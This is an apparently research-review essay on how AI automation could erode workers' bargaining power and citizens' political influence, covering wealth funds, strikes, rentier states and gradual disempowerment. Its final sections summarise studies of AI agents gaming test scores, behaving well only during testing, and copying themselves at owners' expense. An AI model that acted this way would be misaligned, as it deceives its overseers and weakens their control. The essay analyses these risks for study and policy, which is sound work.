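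Dynan and colleagues think that later governments would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate, and that companies would find it harder to avoid paying a shareholder than to avoid a tax. A fund's income would also rise if AI succeeded, which is when taxes on wages would fail. But investors who have lost half their shares once may invest less because they expect to lose more. A government that relies on AI companies' profits also has a reason to protect them from competitors, which could keep prices high. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

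A government could also put shares into an account for each person, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. Owners could choose their own investments, but they could also lose or spend everything. In a fully automated economy, a family that had spent its capital might never be able to earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend. Tighter limits would make the account more like a government-controlled pension.

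Free public services protect people from bad investments, but officials decide what people get. Public jobs would give people something to do as well as an income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans on how to provide an income if robots did almost all paid work, in which 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 percent preferred a monthly cash payment. Care for children and old people might provide many such jobs. But if a machine could do the work just as well for less, part of the wage would be a transfer that lasted only as long as taxpayers were willing to pay it.

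All these designs assume that citizens can still secure them when employers no longer need their work. In poor countries, even that political power might not be enough, because there may be little capital to tax or share. Korinek considers the worldwide distribution of income the most severe part of the problem. A displaced garment worker in a country with few robots would depend on voters elsewhere, who have never had to share their national income with foreigners on anything like the scale required.

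## Bargaining power and political influence without needed labour

People have often gone on strike for better pay, pensions or the vote. Strikes work because employers, and sometimes governments, lose money during them. The more easily machines can replace the strikers, the smaller that loss is.

### What an employer loses when a worker leaves

Suppose an hour of a technician's work is worth £50 to her employer, and the best job she could get elsewhere pays £20. If nobody else can do the work, any wage between £20 and £50 leaves both of them better off than if she left. They bargain over the £30 in between, and if they split it equally, she earns £35.

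Then a machine comes on the market that does the same work for £30 an hour. If she left, the employer would now lose £30 an hour instead of £50, so £30 is the most she can ask for. An equal split gives her £25. Her pay has fallen by £10 an hour even though the employer hasn't bought a machine.

| Cost of a machine for an hour's work | Most the employer will pay | Her wage | Employer's loss from an hour's strike |
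|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do it | £50 | £35 | £15 |
| £40 | £40 | £30 | £10 |
| £30 | £30 | £25 | £5 |
| £20 | £20 | £20 | £0 |
| £5 | £5 | She takes the £20 job | – |

In the last row, the employer won't offer her more than £5. If a contract kept her pay at £20, a strike would save the employer £15 an hour. If other firms can also use the machine, the £20 job may no longer exist.

Workers gained by striking together because replacing a whole workforce at once used to be much harder than replacing one person. An employer who can rent 500 more copies of an AI system the same afternoon no longer faces that difficulty. Replacing strikers who do physical work takes longer because robots have to be installed. Workers who are still hard to replace can also bargain over automation. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days and won a pay rise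 of about 62 percent over six years. The contract they reached the following January also limited automation in the ports.

A low labour share doesn't always mean workers have little bargaining power. If a hundred engineers keep a country's power stations running and nothing can replace them, they may earn a tiny fraction of national income, yet a strike would stop almost everything. Under near-full automation, a few such groups could have more leverage than any union has today, while most people have none.

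### Threats, unions and pay so far

The threat of automation seems to lower pay even before machines arrive. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used American survey data and an index of how easily each job could be automated, and found that the threat reduced wages more where unions were stronger. In a model of booms and slumps, Leduc and Liu (2024) found that the threat grows in booms, when workers would normally win higher pay.

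Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studied the gap between what German manufacturing workers add to revenue and what they earn. At the average firm, workers received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. This seems to conflict with Arnoud's result. Perhaps strong unions in the United States had won higher pay, so their members had more to lose, while German unions were better able to protect what they had won.

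Paying workers more than their next-best option also gives firms a reason to automate their jobs. Suppose a factory job pays £27 an hour, and the worker could produce and earn £20 an hour elsewhere. Replacing the worker with a machine that costs £24 an hour saves the firm £3 an hour. But the worker loses £7 an hour, so the economy as a whole is £4 an hour worse off.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation in the United States moved people out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35 percent more than their alternatives. That loss explains a fifth of the fall in relative pay among the groups most exposed to automation. It also cancelled 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gain, which would otherwise have been 3 percent over the period. The estimates treat the extra pay in each job as fixed, so they leave out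 the wage cuts that workers accept to avoid being replaced by machines.

Economists disagree about how much automation has contributed to workers' loss of bargaining power. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, argue that it played a large part in the fall of the American labour share over the previous 20 years. Stansbury and Summers (2020) also attribute the fall to a loss of worker power, but they trace that loss to weaker unions and more ruthless management. They doubt that growing monopoly power is the cause, because it is hard to reconcile with the low unemployment and low inflation of the period. If they are right, better labour laws could reverse part of the loss, at least while employers still need workers.

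### Why governments have needed people

Governments have also depended on people to pay taxes, produce goods, staff offices and fight. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to suppress demonstrations joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. An army of machines would not change sides like this unless somebody had designed it to refuse certain orders.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who were likely to tax them. In their account, a mere promise of money would not have worked because nobody would have believed it.

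Suppose serious unrest breaks out about one year in ten, and a revolution would gain each poor person £5 a year from then on. The elite can offer each of them £20 while the unrest lasts, but everyone expects the payments to stop when it ends. Over 30 years, a poor person could expect about £80 from such payments and £150 from a revolution. If the vote would let the poor get £6 a year each through taxes, it is worth £180 to each of them, so they prefer it to revolution, and the elite would rather pay those taxes than lose everything.

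In a later book quoted by Cochrane, Acemoglu and Robinson count strikes, demonstrations and riots among the threats that force elites to make concessions. Some evidence supports this theory. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the idea more widely, using revolutionary events in other countries to measure the threat at home, and found that this threat made European governments more likely to extend the vote.

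The theory doesn't fit every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any danger of revolution, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, although the economy had always depended on their work. Being needed was also not enough, because labour has given people influence when they could refuse to provide it. Plantations in the American South relied completely on enslaved people, who gained no political power from their work because their owners could force them to do it.

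### Oil-rich states

Some governments already get much of their income without needing many workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) draws a comparison with rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. By the paper's figures, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, the average rich country got 11.5 percent of its revenue from taxes on companies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether AI makes other countries' revenue more like that of the oil states.

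A government that lives on oil gains little money from educating its people or keeping them healthy. But rulers with similar incomes have behaved differently. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and most people remained extremely poor.

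Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what rulers thought they had to do to stay in power. This supports the view that people need some hold over their rulers, but it also means that rulers don't automatically neglect people who lose their economic value. *Position* (2026), which applies the comparison to AI, is therefore wrong to describe most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman alike as living in abject poverty.

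The evidence on democracy is also mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway has stayed democratic as an oil producer. Botswana has held elections throughout its decades as a major diamond producer, and its governing party handed over power peacefully after losing in 2024.

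Both countries had elected governments before they found their oil or diamonds, so it may be easier for strong institutions to survive a new source of wealth than for weak ones to become strong after it arrives. But neither country is a test of a state that needs no workers, because Norway still taxes wages heavily and both countries still have human police officers, soldiers and officials.

### Two arguments about losing influence

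Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power, by voting or by force. If AI does the work, the financial reason disappears. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government would no longer gain future taxpayers by funding schools. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and its owners still need people to run the army and the government.

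Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument, which has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
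3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses of influence spread, because money can buy political power and political power can bring in more money.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to survive.

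Companies and governments could bring this about just by continuing to hand over decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, even if no AI system plans a takeover. Drago and Laine mainly worry that powerful people will neglect everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the powerful could lose control too.

A basic income would not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would make the state solely responsible for supporting people, and recipients would rely on a government that no longer needed their labour.

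### How much automation the arguments need

Most of the premises could come true long before machines can do everything.

| What has to be true | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strikes cost employers little | Machines that can replace those particular workers |
| Governments get little revenue from wages | A low labour share |
| Ordinary consumers buy only a small part of output | A low labour share and concentrated ownership |
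| People cannot follow or overrule economic decisions | AI that manages firms, even if people still do physical work |
| Governments can enforce orders without people's help | Automated police, soldiers and officials |
| No group of workers can stop the economy | Full automation, or something very close to it |

Drago and Laine's claim about motives doesn't depend on the level of automation. If powerful people also care about others for moral reasons, or want to live in a decent country, losing the financial reason to care matters less.

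It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence, and it accepts that depending on AI need not go that far. People depend completely on electricity, for instance, but still regulate the companies that supply it. As long as a few groups of workers can stop the economy, or soldiers can refuse orders, people still have ways to recover lost influence.

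*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. The objection has some force, since a gradual process gives people years to react. But they would have to act together, and the early stages may look harmless; for example, the first firm to let AI choose its suppliers takes no power from anyone.

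### Power without a wage

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have political power without working. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 percent, and they have almost always done so. Pensioners get these increases by voting rather than by threatening to strike.

Pensioners show that a large minority can keep its political influence without working. But they vote in countries that still need most other adults to work. Many have children whose work matters to the economy, and younger voters expect to draw a pension themselves. Pensioners are therefore weaker evidence about a country where nobody's work matters.

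The right to vote does not legally depend on wages. A government that wanted to ignore an election would need officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and they could refuse even if labour received only 5 percent of national income. The vote may therefore be fairly secure until machines take over law enforcement, when it may become much less so. On this reasoning, automating the police and the army would be a greater danger to democracy than automating factories and offices.

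Property rights don't depend on wages either, and shareholders can vote on how a company is run. But most people own too few shares to influence the outcome. *Capital in the 22nd Century* warns that very concentrated ownership of capital would also concentrate political and military power. Owners might still be generous, because supporting everyone would cost a tiny part of a much larger economy. In Drago and Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital have almost no chance of affecting anything beyond their own circle.

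AI could also help citizens organise. A residents' group with no money for lawyers could use it to check a budget, draft a law or find others with the same complaint. For this reason, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that serves individual users. But governments would have similar tools, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that AI allows surveillance and control on a new scale. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether citizens or governments gain more.

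Citizens have more leverage now than they would after automation, so the timing of laws matters. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI use while they still have a reason to look after people. Politicians have at least started to discuss the subject. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that such politics can deal with who supervises workers, who monitors them and who has authority over the technology, as well as with compensating people who have lost their jobs.

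### When AI systems make the economic decisions

Suppose AI systems decide what factories make, which businesses get loans and whom firms hire. Owners could still set the goals and replace a system they disliked, but competition would limit how closely they could supervise it. If a bank has a person review every business loan, adding £200 and two days to each, it will lose many customers to a rival whose AI decides within a second. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions then come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

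A regulator could require every bank to have people review its loans, so that no bank would lose customers to competitors that skipped the review. But if each reviewer had to approve 500 loans a day, they could do little more than press a button. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that formal authority can outlast real influence. The British monarch, for example, still signs every law but hasn't refused one since 1708.

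Consumers steer production only to the extent that they buy its output. If an economy produces £1,000 of goods and households buy £800 of them, firms have to pay attention to what households want. If households buy £100 and the other £900 consists of chips, robots and data centres that firms sell to one another, consumer choice directly guides only a tenth of output. In principle, the machines are for producing consumer goods later, but their owners could keep postponing that.

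Governments have stronger powers. *The Digital Gorilla* lists bans, export controls, nationalisation and switches that shut systems down, while citizens can protest or refuse to use AI. These powers follow the same bargaining logic as the technician's wage. A threat to switch off an AI system is credible only if the country can manage without it. If AI runs payments, electricity and food deliveries, and nobody remembers how to do those jobs, switching it off could hurt voters more than the problem they objected to. Keeping backup systems and people trained to run them would cost money every year, but it would preserve the government's ability to carry out its threat.

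### Whether competition keeps AI systems in line

Competition might partly replace supervision, since a firm whose AI wasted resources would earn less than its rivals. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, tests this idea with a model of the whole economy. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of compute. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing software tests without producing working software. Pinter calls the compute spent on this score "diversion".

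When agents across the economy divert more compute, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less.

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter mentions the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such harm reduces profits but not the agents' scores, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents and they divert more compute. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3 or 87 percent of their compute.

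In one example, automation cuts the share of tasks that need people from 65 to 55 percent, and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of compute because useful AI work has become more valuable. But lower wages now do less to restrain the agents, and Pinter's equations imply that this restraint would disappear once no task needed people. The example also keeps total compute fixed, and firms could cancel the fall in diversion by installing more.

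Pinter asked four language models for realistic values. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of compute, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance each year of an economy-wide loss. In two of the scenarios the models supplied, that yearly chance was 68 and 83 percent. All of these figures are weak evidence because they are AI systems' guesses about how AI systems would behave.

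Ely and Szentes (2023), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a more worrying result by assuming that AI helps produce more AI. In their model, a system that directs production towards copying itself can spread and replace systems that serve their owners well. Unless owners can observe perfectly what the systems are doing, the only stable outcome under competition reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels.

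*The Selfish Machine* answers a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. It argues that people choose which AI systems to keep and can choose obedient ones, much as farmers bred docile animals. It accepts that systems that reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether buyers can recognise an obedient system. Farmers could see which bulls were aggressive, but an AI system may behave well only during testing.

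Competition between AI developers could also protect users, even if no developer shares their interests. In an example from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), each drug company offers doctors an AI adviser that favours its own drugs. A doctor who consults all of them can do as well as one who has a perfectly honest adviser, because the biases cancel out. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different interests, if developers can adapt their models to each user.

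The result depends on developers having different biases. If every developer earns more when customers hand over more decisions to AI, all the advisers may recommend doing so, and a user who compares them will get the same bad advice from each.
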